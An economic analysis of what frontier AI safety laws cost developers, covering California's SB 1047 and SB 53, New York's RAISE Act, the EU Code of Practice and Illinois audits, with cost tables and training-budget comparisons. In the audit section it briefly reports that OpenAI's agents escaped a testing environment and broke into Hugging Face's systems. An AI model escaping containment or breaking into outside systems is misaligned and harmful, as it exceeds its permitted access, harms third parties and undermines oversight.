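| Labor Commissioner | Enforcing whistleblower protections | Unknown, possibly significant |
| Courts | Hearing cases, at about $1,000 per courtroom hour | Unknown |

The Department of Justice's $2 million would pay for eight positions (lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries) and some outside consultants. The department said it would need extra money from the legislature to cover the cost.

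The $2.5 million estimate for CalCompute is less certain. The Government Operations Agency could not break it down, and the committee's own estimate ranged from the high hundreds of thousands to the low millions of dollars. The money would pay contractors to plan the cluster and write a report, not buy any computers, and it is unrelated to what developers must do. Adding up the table to get "the cost of SB 53" would therefore count more for a report on public computing than for a year of enforcing the law.

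The analysis does not estimate developers' own costs, even though the July version required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030. The developer would pay the auditor's fee, which might have been several hundred thousand dollars a year if Mowshowitz's market was roughly right. The state would have had little to do, because each auditor would send the Attorney General only a high-level summary. When the final act dropped the audit, the fiscal estimate could therefore have stayed almost the same while developers' costs fell a good deal.

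Changes within the government can alter the state's costs while leaving a developer's much the same. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill's 5 September version, under which the state's emergency office would handle incident reports. Part of the Department of Justice's estimate was therefore out of date within weeks, but a developer would have had much the same report to write whichever office received it.

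### When developers pay for the regulator

The state's costs become developers' costs when it charges the companies it regulates. Neither SB 53 nor the final SB 1047 did this, but a proposed California ballot measure would. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the legislature's fiscal adviser, estimated the measure's cost in a letter of 20 January 2026, which the state's Director of Finance also signed.

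The measure would create a seven-member California AI Safety Commission with far more power than the board in SB 1047. It would register companies, audit them, certify their plans for preventing harm every year and, in limited circumstances, delay an increase in a system's capabilities. According to the letter, setting up and running the commission would cost "tens of millions of dollars annually", and fees, assessments and penalties on companies would cover most of it. That is at least ten times what the Department of Justice expected to spend on SB 53. The estimate would be a poor guide to the cost of the smaller bodies in SB 1047, because it is for a regulator that approves companies' plans in advance.

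Suppose such a regulator has a budget of $30 million a year and splits it equally among ten companies:

$30 million ÷ 10 = $3 million per company per year

The amount depends heavily on how many companies share the cost. The first row below is hypothetical because taxpayers pay to enforce SB 53.

| Regulator's yearly budget | Five companies | Ten companies | Fifteen companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million, as for SB 53 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $133,000 |
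| $6 million, for 24 staff | $1.2 million | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| $30 million | $6 million | $3 million | $2 million |

A $3 million fee is about twice the $1.5 million that The Future Society's memo implies for complying with rules on one very large model. The whole fee would also be an added cost of the law, because no developer would pay a regulator's salaries unless required to. The fee could therefore cost a developer more than testing and paperwork, at least on the low estimates of those. But the fee is yearly and the memo's figure is per model, so a developer that trained two such models in a year would pay about as much in fees as for the compliance work.

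Under the ballot measure, most companies would pay a yearly assessment of up to 0.5% of their California revenue, though some would pay according to their spending on AI research in the state. At the maximum rate, a company with $600 million of California revenue would pay $3 million, and one with $100 million would pay $500,000. Raising $30 million this way would require at least $6 billion in combined California revenue. Companies would also pay a registration fee that rises with revenue, and the state could lend the commission up to $10 million to get started.

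A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 20% of its Californian revenue. For the company with $600 million in revenue there, the maximum would be $120 million, or 40 times its annual assessment.

The Legislative Analyst's Office also considered whether companies would respond by changing their research or investment in California, which would affect tax revenue. It called this "uncertain" and gave no figure. The measure includes prison sentences for some deliberate violations and a regulator that could delay a company's work, so it would give companies more reason to leave than SB 1047 would have.

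The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, also needs staff and money, but Articles 53 and 55 don't require providers to help fund it. Under those articles, a larger AI Office budget would raise a provider's direct costs only if the extra staff asked the provider for more documents, answers or tests.

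## How much of the required safety work was new

When a law requires work that a developer already does, complying costs little beyond the paperwork. People who called SB 1047 cheap and people who called it burdensome disagreed partly about how much of the required work developers were already doing. The best evidence is what five leading developers had made public about their safety work by September 2024, when Newsom vetoed the bill.

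### What developers already did in 2024

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The company promised to rate each model's risk from low to critical in four areas, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and to release only models rated medium or lower with safeguards taken into account. In August 2024 it published a system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's safety tests. The card included work by METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test frontier models.

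Anthropic had followed a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, which required stronger security and safeguards once its models reached specific levels of capability. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported testing for biological, cyber and autonomy risks. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 but did not expect to implement it fully until early 2025. It had already tested its Gemini models for dangerous capabilities.

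Meta had no such framework in 2024, but it reported in July that it had tested whether Llama 3 helped people plan cyberattacks or chemical and biological attacks. xAI released Grok-2 in August without a system card. Both companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework. They did so in February 2025, although xAI's was a draft.

The table compares these practices with the main duties. All but one of the rows are for SB 1047.

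| Duty | Already done | Partly done | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety protocol | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta, xAI |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
| Protecting weights against well-funded attackers | | All five | |
| Shutting down every copy the developer controls | | All five | |
| Anonymous internal channel with monthly updates | | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI | xAI |
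| Yearly outside audit of compliance | | | All five |
| Incident reports to the state within 72 hours | | | All five |
| Signed yearly compliance statement | | | All five |
| Public summary of training content (EU) | | | All five |

Some of these ratings are judgement calls. xAI may have run tests that it did not publish, in which case less of the work was new to it. Google and Meta are rated "partly" for the internal channel because American listed companies must already accept anonymous complaints about their accounting. The "already done" rating is generous to Anthropic and OpenAI, because SB 1047 required a protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it, and both companies had written theirs for their own use.

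The three developers that had safety frameworks were already doing most of the technical work SB 1047 required. For them, the bill would mainly have added duties to prove to outsiders that they had done the work, through audits, signed statements and incident reports. Lawyers and compliance staff can do most of that, apart from the audit. Meta and xAI would also have had to add testing and a safety protocol, although both had already promised a protocol.

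### Bores's claim that companies would change little

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, made the strongest public claim that such laws add little work. He wrote that the act "will not require many changes" from what the vast majority of AI companies were doing, in a passage that Rinehart quoted in June 2025. According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, Bores also said the bill largely replicated voluntary commitments, such as safety plans and red teaming, that several companies had made under President Biden and at Seoul.

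Opponents accepted part of this. In *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign document against the bill, American Innovators Network argued that many developers already followed internal safety protocols, and that the act would duplicate these and add bureaucracy. Both sides therefore agreed that much of the safety work was already under way, but disagreed about how much the bureaucracy would cost. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, concluded that it was "bending over backwards" to avoid imposing substantial costs, even if the state enforced it as harshly as possible.

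Bores's claim fits Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2024. Meta and xAI had also published frameworks by the time he made it in 2025, so it was more accurate then than it would have been during the debate over SB 1047.

But Bores wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that laboratories were already shortening their safety evaluations. He described a developer that spends six months on safety tests, loses customers to a rival that spends three, and then cuts its own tests to three months, two and finally one. If so, a law that keeps the tests at six months adds five months of testing that the developer would otherwise have skipped. The five evaluators in The Future Society's memo would cost about €600,000 for those five months, and the later launch would cost a company with large revenue much more.

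Outside testers have since reported the same trend. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some said they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. The incremental cost of a law therefore depends on when one measures the baseline. A law that costs a company almost nothing in its first year may cost more in its third, if competition would otherwise have pushed the company to test less by then.

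### Computing for evaluations

The Future Society and Rinehart both left out the computing that evaluations use. The clearest public prices come from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, which covers the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs AI agents on public benchmarks. HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks. That is $1.84 per attempt, or about $4,400 per model. An independent researcher spent $46,000 on 242 runs, each covering a whole benchmark, at about $190 per run. The cost of one run varied by four orders of magnitude across HAL's tasks.

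Tests for dangerous capabilities should cost far more than $4,400 per model, because the tester has to find the most a model can do, which takes more attempts, longer tasks and more expensive settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, also recommends testing versions of a model without its safety guardrails, to find out what could happen if the guardrails failed. A developer that follows this advice tests at least two versions of the model.

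It is hard to say whether the price of testing will rise or fall. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier estimated that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls between ninefold and 900-fold a year, so last year's tests are cheap to repeat on a small new model. But a developer at the frontier needs harder tests, and models do better on many tasks when they reason for longer, which uses more computing.

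Some tests also need expensive materials. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark, in which models had to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp would have to buy information about these flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. The test would lose value as software makers found and fixed the flaws.

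### Outside evaluators and auditors

Evaluators' budgets give a rough idea of what outside testing costs. *Apollo Research*, a wiki page, quotes estimates from the blog Astral Codex Ten of $5 million a year for METR and $15 million for Apollo. The blogger guessed that OpenAI would need $25 million to replicate the work of both, assuming that a laboratory would have to pay higher salaries than a non-profit. These are one outsider's estimates, but they are for organisations that do this work, whereas The Future Society had to borrow some of its prices from the certification of electrical and construction products.

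A newer organisation gives a price for staff. AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, a summary of a Fortune article, reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) was seeking $13 million to fund 14 staff for two years:

$13 million ÷ (14 × 2) = about $464,000 per person per year

This figure presumably includes offices, travel and administration as well as pay. It is close to the top salary in The Future Society's memo and more than twice the memo's salary for operations and legal staff.

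Developers do not necessarily pay for outside evaluations today. Donors fund AVERI, and Brundage and colleagues describe arrangements that developers and evaluators negotiate one contract at a time, on terms the public rarely sees. Governments also pay for some testing. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reported in 2026 that CAISI, a US government centre that tests models, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements are voluntary, and the government pays its own testers. In all these cases the developer mainly provides access, staff time and perhaps computing. A law requiring developers to hire evaluators would therefore turn some of today's donated and public spending into a cost for companies.

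The cost also depends on how thorough the work is. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. It requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a review of the whole company, not just its models. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

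The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach is an example of a low-cost review. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked on seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. At The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day, those 18 days of work would cost $54,000, not counting preparation and writing. A full yearly audit of a company's compliance would surely take longer.

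Withholding access may make an audit more expensive. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, varying how much of a model's internal workings the auditor could see, how many questions the auditor could ask and how large a program the auditor used to analyse the results. When the task was to measure how differently a model treated two groups of people, extra data and computing helped more than deeper access. When the task was to detect whether a company had swapped in a false answer, access was decisive. So a developer worried about trade secrets can sometimes offer an auditor more computing instead of deeper access. The simulations used small analysis programs and don't show how much the extra computing would cost.

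Requiring auditors to be independent may raise the price of an audit further. Brundage and colleagues say other professions often treat an auditor as dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. If a frontier developer paid $1.4 million for an audit, the auditor would need at least $9.3 million in total fees to stay within the 15% limit. Few organisations that specialise in frontier models could earn the rest from other clients, because there are few frontier developers. Large accounting or security firms could, but they would have to hire or subcontract people who understand the models. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit may be necessary for AI.

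### Security for the company and security for the law

Security could be the largest cost, and it is the hardest to attribute to a law, because a company has its own reasons to protect a model that cost $100 million or more in computing to train.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing a model's weights, and that the theft would cost the developer $200 million in lost business. A new security system halves the chance. It saves the developer

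1% × $200 million = $2 million a year

Suppose a security system would reduce a developer's expected losses from model theft by $2 million a year. If the system costs $1 million a year, the developer should buy it even without a law. If it costs $5 million, the developer would have no commercial reason to buy it, but a law might require it because a thief could use the model to hurt other people. The compliance budget would then rise by $5 million, although the lower risk would offset $2 million of that.

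Meta's Llama models are different because anyone can download the weights once Meta releases them. Protecting the weights therefore matters only before release, and a thief would gain little more than earlier access.

The amount of new security work also depends on which attackers a developer has to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, describes five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to stopping the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Companies will usually pay to stop amateurs and ordinary criminals even without a law. SB 1047 would have required protection against sophisticated attackers, and stopping the intelligence service of a large country can require isolated networks, stricter control of hardware and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Those measures also add an indirect cost by slowing down research.

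### A low, a middle and a high estimate

The estimate below is for a developer that releases two models a year under a law with SB 1047's duties. It applies AVERI's figure of $464,000 per person to all staff. The quantities are assumptions that readers can replace with their own.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house evaluators, working all year | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Evaluation computing, per model | $0.1 million | $1 million | $10 million |
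| Outside evaluators, per year | $0.5 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| Auditors, working all year | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Legal and reporting staff | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Weight security, per year | $5 million | $20 million | $70 million |
| Share of testing done only because of the law | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of security bought only because of the law | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The low case has five evaluators, slightly more than the 4.4 that The Future Society's memo implies for two models of 10^26 operations. The middle and high cases have 15 and 50. Computing costs in the three cases are roughly 20, 200 and 2,000 times what HAL spent per model. Spending on outside evaluators in the low case would cover two of the memo's stringent evaluations. In the middle case it is a fifth of METR's and Apollo's estimated combined budget, as if five developers shared it, and in the high case it is half.

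One auditor costs about $464,000 a year, close to the $500,000 in Mowshowitz's prediction market. One legal employee costs a little less than Rinehart's highest first-year estimate for the RAISE Act. The security amounts have the weakest basis because they don't come from a published budget. They would pay for about 11, 43 and 151 people, or fewer people and more equipment.

| Yearly cost, $ million | Low: direct | Low: incremental | Middle: direct | Middle: incremental | High: direct | High: incremental |
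|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 3.0 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 53.2 | 26.6 |
| Compliance audit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Legal and reporting work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Weight security | 5.0 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 35.0 |
| Total | 9.0 | 1.7 | 36.2 | 11.5 | 133.4 | 71.8 |

Some columns don't add up exactly to their totals because of rounding. Testing includes in-house staff, computing and outside evaluators. All of the audit and legal work counts as new because no developer in the 2024 comparison was doing it.

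On these assumptions, the law adds about $11.5 million a year in the middle case. The Future Society's memo implies about $3 million for two models, so the published estimates could be nearly four times too low for this developer. They could also be too high, since the law adds only $1.7 million in the low case, where the developer already does most of the testing and has bought nearly all the security.

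The high case is possible but unlikely, since it assumes a high value for every item. Its testing bill of $53 million is more than double what the blogger thought OpenAI would need to replicate METR and Apollo. Security makes up almost half of the high case's incremental cost, so an opponent's best argument that the law was expensive would be about security. The opponent would need to show what security the company had already bought and what more the law would make it buy.

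For a developer that did no testing before the law, all the testing costs would be new, and the yearly total in the middle case would rise from $11.5 million to $21.2 million. xAI was probably closer to this position in 2024 than Anthropic was, which suggests that the law would have cost the least for companies that already did the most testing.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Since August 2025, companies have had to meet the EU duties and choose how to show that they do. The EU's Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) notes that the safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

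A company that signs the safety chapter commits to writing a framework for managing systemic risks, analysing those risks for each model and deciding whether they are acceptable. It also agrees to take safety and security measures, send the AI Office a report on each model, assign clear responsibility inside the company and report serious incidents. *LawAI Research Notes II*, a memo on audits, describes the model report as including independent outside evaluations and independent security reviews. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), providers must also give external evaluators free access to their models.

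The Code therefore calls for more outside scrutiny than most developers arranged in 2024, yet most of them signed. Kroet (2025) reported that the first signatories included 26 companies, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists Anthropic as a signatory. Meta refused to sign.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. The choice is informative, because that chapter contains most of the expensive work. A company that objected mainly to the cost of safety duties would have left out the safety chapter and signed the other two.

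Bores and Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Senate, cited the signatures in New York State Senate's *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), where they called the claim that developers could not follow such rules "always a lie". The signatures are good evidence that large developers can do the work. They are weaker evidence that the work is cheap, because the EU AI Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. Signing also has benefits. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. A company might sign even if it found the Code burdensome, as long as proving compliance another way looked worse.

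None of the signatories appears to have published how many staff it assigned to the Code or what it spent. The cost of any extra work prompted by the Commission's new power to impose fines may not appear in any company's accounts until 2027.

### SB 53 since January 2026

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main duties. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report for each new model, report critical safety incidents, run an internal channel for whistleblowers and tell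 the relevant employees about their rights.

Much of the required safety work fits into documents that companies already wrote. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that a developer can put the transparency report inside a system card, and that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. A company largely decides what its framework promises, and California can then penalise it for breaking those promises. This keeps costs low for a developer that promises little, and gives it a reason not to promise more.

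The new work is mostly for lawyers. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises general counsel to work out which uses count as "deployment", decide when a company has "discovered" an incident, identify the employees the whistleblower rules protect, and schedule the filings with the state. Most of these tasks need doing only once, but the summaries recur four times a year and the framework needs a yearly review. The four legal staff in the middle case should be more than enough.

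Incident reports have cost less than one might expect. Goyal and colleagues found that the Hugging Face breach, the most prominent AI incident of the year, did not trigger a mandatory report under SB 53, California's main law on frontier models. This is because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

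One dispute suggests that companies may struggle to keep even their own promises. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest releases. This is an accusation, not a finding by the Attorney General. If the accusation is right, OpenAI was not routinely doing what it had committed to in writing, and complying would have been new work after all. The comparison with 2024 practice has the same weakness, since it relies on what companies published about themselves.

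The cost of SB 53 could still rise. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes choices California faces in implementing the law, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how the state should sort through incident reports. It also recommends stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents, either of which would move companies towards the middle case. New York's law, unlike California's, charges large developers a share of the state's cost of running its programme, as Gluck notes, and that fee is entirely a new cost.

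### What audits will cost from 2028

SB 1047 would have required a yearly outside audit, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes. Illinois adopted this requirement on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes Illinois as the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices.

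Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest, and must assess the company's compliance and internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted version and a summary, and send both to the state.

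Developers seem less worried about outside scrutiny than they were in 2024. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. On the day the state House passed it, OpenAI also published a governance framework designed to fit the California, New York and Illinois laws. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all now want outsiders to test frontier models before release. If they mean it, some of the cost of outside testing will no longer be an added cost of regulation, because the companies would pay for it anyway.

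A developer may also be able to use one set of documents for several governments. *LawAI Research Notes II* proposes adapting the EU Code's model report, with its outside evaluations and security reviews, for states that want audits and for those that want only transparency. The rules may not stay aligned for long, though. In September 2026, Newsom approved two bills that set up a framework for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems (MLex, 2026).

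The first Illinois audits will take place when there are few qualified auditors, so early prices may be higher than later ones. These will also be the first audits that developers pay for because a law requires them, but the published reports must include only the auditors' findings, not their fees.

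## Compliance costs set against the $100 million threshold and real training budgets

Whether $1.5 million in compliance costs is a lot for one model depends on what it is compared with. As a percentage of the value that the training chips lost during training, it can be twenty times higher than as a percentage of their full price. The Future Society called compliance costs negligible after dividing them by an investment that was mostly the full price of the chips. Critics rarely calculated a percentage because few of them had an estimate of the compliance cost.

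### Four prices for GPT-4

GPT-4 is the best example because outsiders have estimated its cost in several ways. The Future Society estimated that compliance for a model of its size would cost about €1.03 million ($1.1 million at the exchange rate the memo used for chips), which it reported as 0.22% of a €457 million investment.

A few months later, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), from the research institute Epoch AI and Stanford University, estimated that the same model cost $40 million to train. Their figure is much lower because it is an amortised cost, which includes only the value the chips lost during the run, plus electricity. They assumed that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve in performance per dollar, about 28% a year.

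Suppose a developer pays $800 million for a cluster, starts training a year after the chips first went on sale, and trains for three months. By then the cluster is worth 72% of what it cost. The yearly rate of loss in their formula is 0.32, so the run uses up

$800 million × 0.72 × 0.32 × 0.25 = about $46 million

The example is close to the $40 million estimate for GPT-4, which is based on the hours its chips worked. A compliance cost of $1.1 million is 2.8% of $40 million, more than twelve times the share that The Future Society published.

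Another method multiplies the hours by the rent that cloud companies charge. The Future Society used cloud rent as a stand-in for the amortised cost, but Cottier and colleagues found that cloud rent gave figures about twice the amortised cost on average. They expected this because leading developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. If GPT-4 was typical, its run would have cost about $80 million at cloud prices, and compliance would cost 1.4% of that. SB 1047 used this kind of price for its $100 million threshold.

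The hardware acquisition cost is the full price of the cluster. Cottier and colleagues estimate it at $800 million for GPT-4, nearly twice The Future Society's figure for hardware. One reason is that The Future Society added 43% to the price of the chips to cover everything else, while Cottier and colleagues started with the price of complete servers and added 23% for the network between them. For the A100 chips that The Future Society assumed, a complete server costs 1.66 times as much as the chips inside it. Compliance costs are 0.14% of the $800 million.

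The last comparison is with what a company spends on research computing in a year. No separate figure exists for OpenAI in 2022, when it trained GPT-4. The Future Society cited reports that OpenAI spent more than $400 million that year on computing and data, which would include running its products.

| What $1.1 million of compliance is divided by | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the final run | $40 million | 2.8% |
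| Final run at cloud prices | About $80 million | 1.4% |
| OpenAI's computing and data, 2022 | Over $400 million | Under 0.3% |
| The Future Society's investment | About $494 million | 0.2% |
| Hardware acquisition cost | $800 million | 0.14% |

All five shares are arithmetically correct, but they answer different questions. The acquisition cost helps show whether a company can raise enough money to train such a model, and yearly research computing is a suitable comparison for costs that recur every year. The amortised cost, or the cloud price for a company that rents its chips, shows how much the law adds to the cost of each model. The Future Society's own estimate of the compliance cost for GPT-4 is between 1% and 3% of the training run's amortised cost or cloud price, which is small but no longer negligible.

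### Experiments and final runs

Before the final training run, developers test ideas at small scale, abandon some of them, generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release. The GPT-4 shares of 1% to 3% leave out all of this work.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model, including failed attempts, fine-tuning and evaluation, took 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run. Counting all of that computing raises the estimated hardware cost of GPT-4 to $90 million. For four models, they also estimated that pay for researchers and engineers, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost, and hardware 47% to 64%. If hardware's share was in that range for GPT-4, the model cost about $140 million to $190 million in total, and $1.1 million of compliance is 0.6% to 0.8% of that.

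Across a whole company, experiments take a much larger part of the budget. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, roughly $500 million of it on the final runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The other two, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026.

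| Developer | Research computing in a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures cover 2024 for OpenAI and, for the Chinese companies, the latest twelve months available in their filings. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, because developers pay for a model's research well before its release.

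The share of research spending that went to final training runs is uncertain for both Chinese companies. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but that is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's filing covers fees paid to outside computing suppliers but not hardware it owned, so its research spending was somewhat higher than $216 million, and the share going to final runs may have been lower.

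By these figures, the final run was about a tenth of research computing at OpenAI, whereas Cottier and colleagues put it at a quarter or more of the computing for a model. Much of the difference comes from what they counted. Cottier and colleagues included only the work on one model, while Denain and Wu included all of the company's research, including basic research and models that were never released. Denain and Wu also measured money instead of operations, which lowers the final run's share because idle chips still cost money and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do.

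In the middle case of the bottom-up estimate, compliance adds $11.5 million a year to the costs of a developer that releases two models a year. That is 2.3% of the $500 million OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024 and 0.23% of what it spent on research computing. The lower share is the better guide to how much the law would have strained OpenAI's budget, because research computing includes the experiments the company needs to make its models.

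### How training costs have changed

The GPT-4 figures are out of date. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, and the data in Cottier and colleagues stop at the end of that year. Between 2016 and 2023 the amortised cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). If that continued, the largest runs would cost about $1 billion each by the start of 2027. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on one run that same year.

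The best public estimate of a 2025 model's training cost is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July of that year. Epoch AI estimated that training it cost $490 million, took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips (about $2 an hour) and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The cost was about twelve times that of GPT-4, which was released a little over two years earlier. If costs had grown 2.4-fold a year, Grok 4 would have cost about eight times as much as GPT-4.

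The most expensive run in Epoch AI's database does not seem to have grown much since then. A chart of the database on Dror Poleg's website puts the record in July 2026 at roughly ten times GPT-4's cost, after adjusting for inflation. The 2.4-fold trend would have taken it to about eighteen times, or some $740 million. Growth may really have slowed, or the largest runs may be missing from the database, which has cost estimates for only some models.

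Developers do not publish the total cost of their closed 2026 models. Anthropic has come closest to disclosing this, in its IPO filing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The filing does not separate training from research, so it does not show what a model such as Claude Opus 5.5 cost.

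If Anthropic spent a tenth of that $5.93 billion on final runs, the same share as OpenAI in 2024, its final runs in those six months cost about $600 million in total. This is a guess based on another company's spending two years earlier, and the $5.93 billion includes some computing that was not for research.

Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year, and Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026. Both companies' totals include the cost of serving customers.

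Hardware has become more expensive too. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Even the $71.8 million a year that the law adds in the high bottom-up case would be 0.2% of that.

The percentage therefore depends heavily on the year. The middle case's $11.5 million is 2.7% of Anthropic's total computing spending in 2023, but about 0.1% of its annualized spending on training, research and internal use in early 2026. Judging the opposition to SB 1047 by today's budgets makes the cost look much smaller than it did in the summer of 2024, when nobody had trained a model above the bill's threshold. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that June that the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of the computing needed for the bill to cover them.

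### Four costs and three budgets

The table compares a range of compliance costs with three budgets: SB 1047's threshold, a training run about the size of Grok 4's, and OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The lowest cost, $0.2 million, is about the middle of the estimates Rinehart got from chatbots for the first year of the RAISE Act, with the work priced at lawyers' wages. The Future Society's memo implies about $1.5 million for one very large model. The $15 million figure is a round number somewhat above the middle bottom-up case. The two highest costs both come from the high bottom-up case. One includes only the spending the law adds, and the other includes everything the developer spends on the required work.

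| Compliance cost | Against $100 million | Against $500 million | Against $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.004% |
| $1.5 million | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| $15 million | 15% | 3% | 0.3% |
| $71.8 million (high case, added by the law) | 72% | 14% | 1.4% |
| $133.4 million (high case, all direct cost) | 133% | 27% | 2.7% |
| **Cost needed to reach 1%** | $1 million | $5 million | $50 million |
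| **Cost needed to reach 5%** | $5 million | $25 million | $250 million |
| **Cost needed to reach 10%** | $10 million | $50 million | $500 million |

The last three rows are easier to judge as numbers of people. At $464,000 a person, the figure used in the bottom-up estimate, $10 million pays for about 22 people for a year, $50 million for 108 and $500 million for nearly 1,100. A developer with a $100 million model could conceivably need 22 people to comply with a demanding law. Any developer would be very unlikely to need 1,100 for the duties in SB 1047 or the EU Act, so direct compliance costs could hardly have reached 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024.

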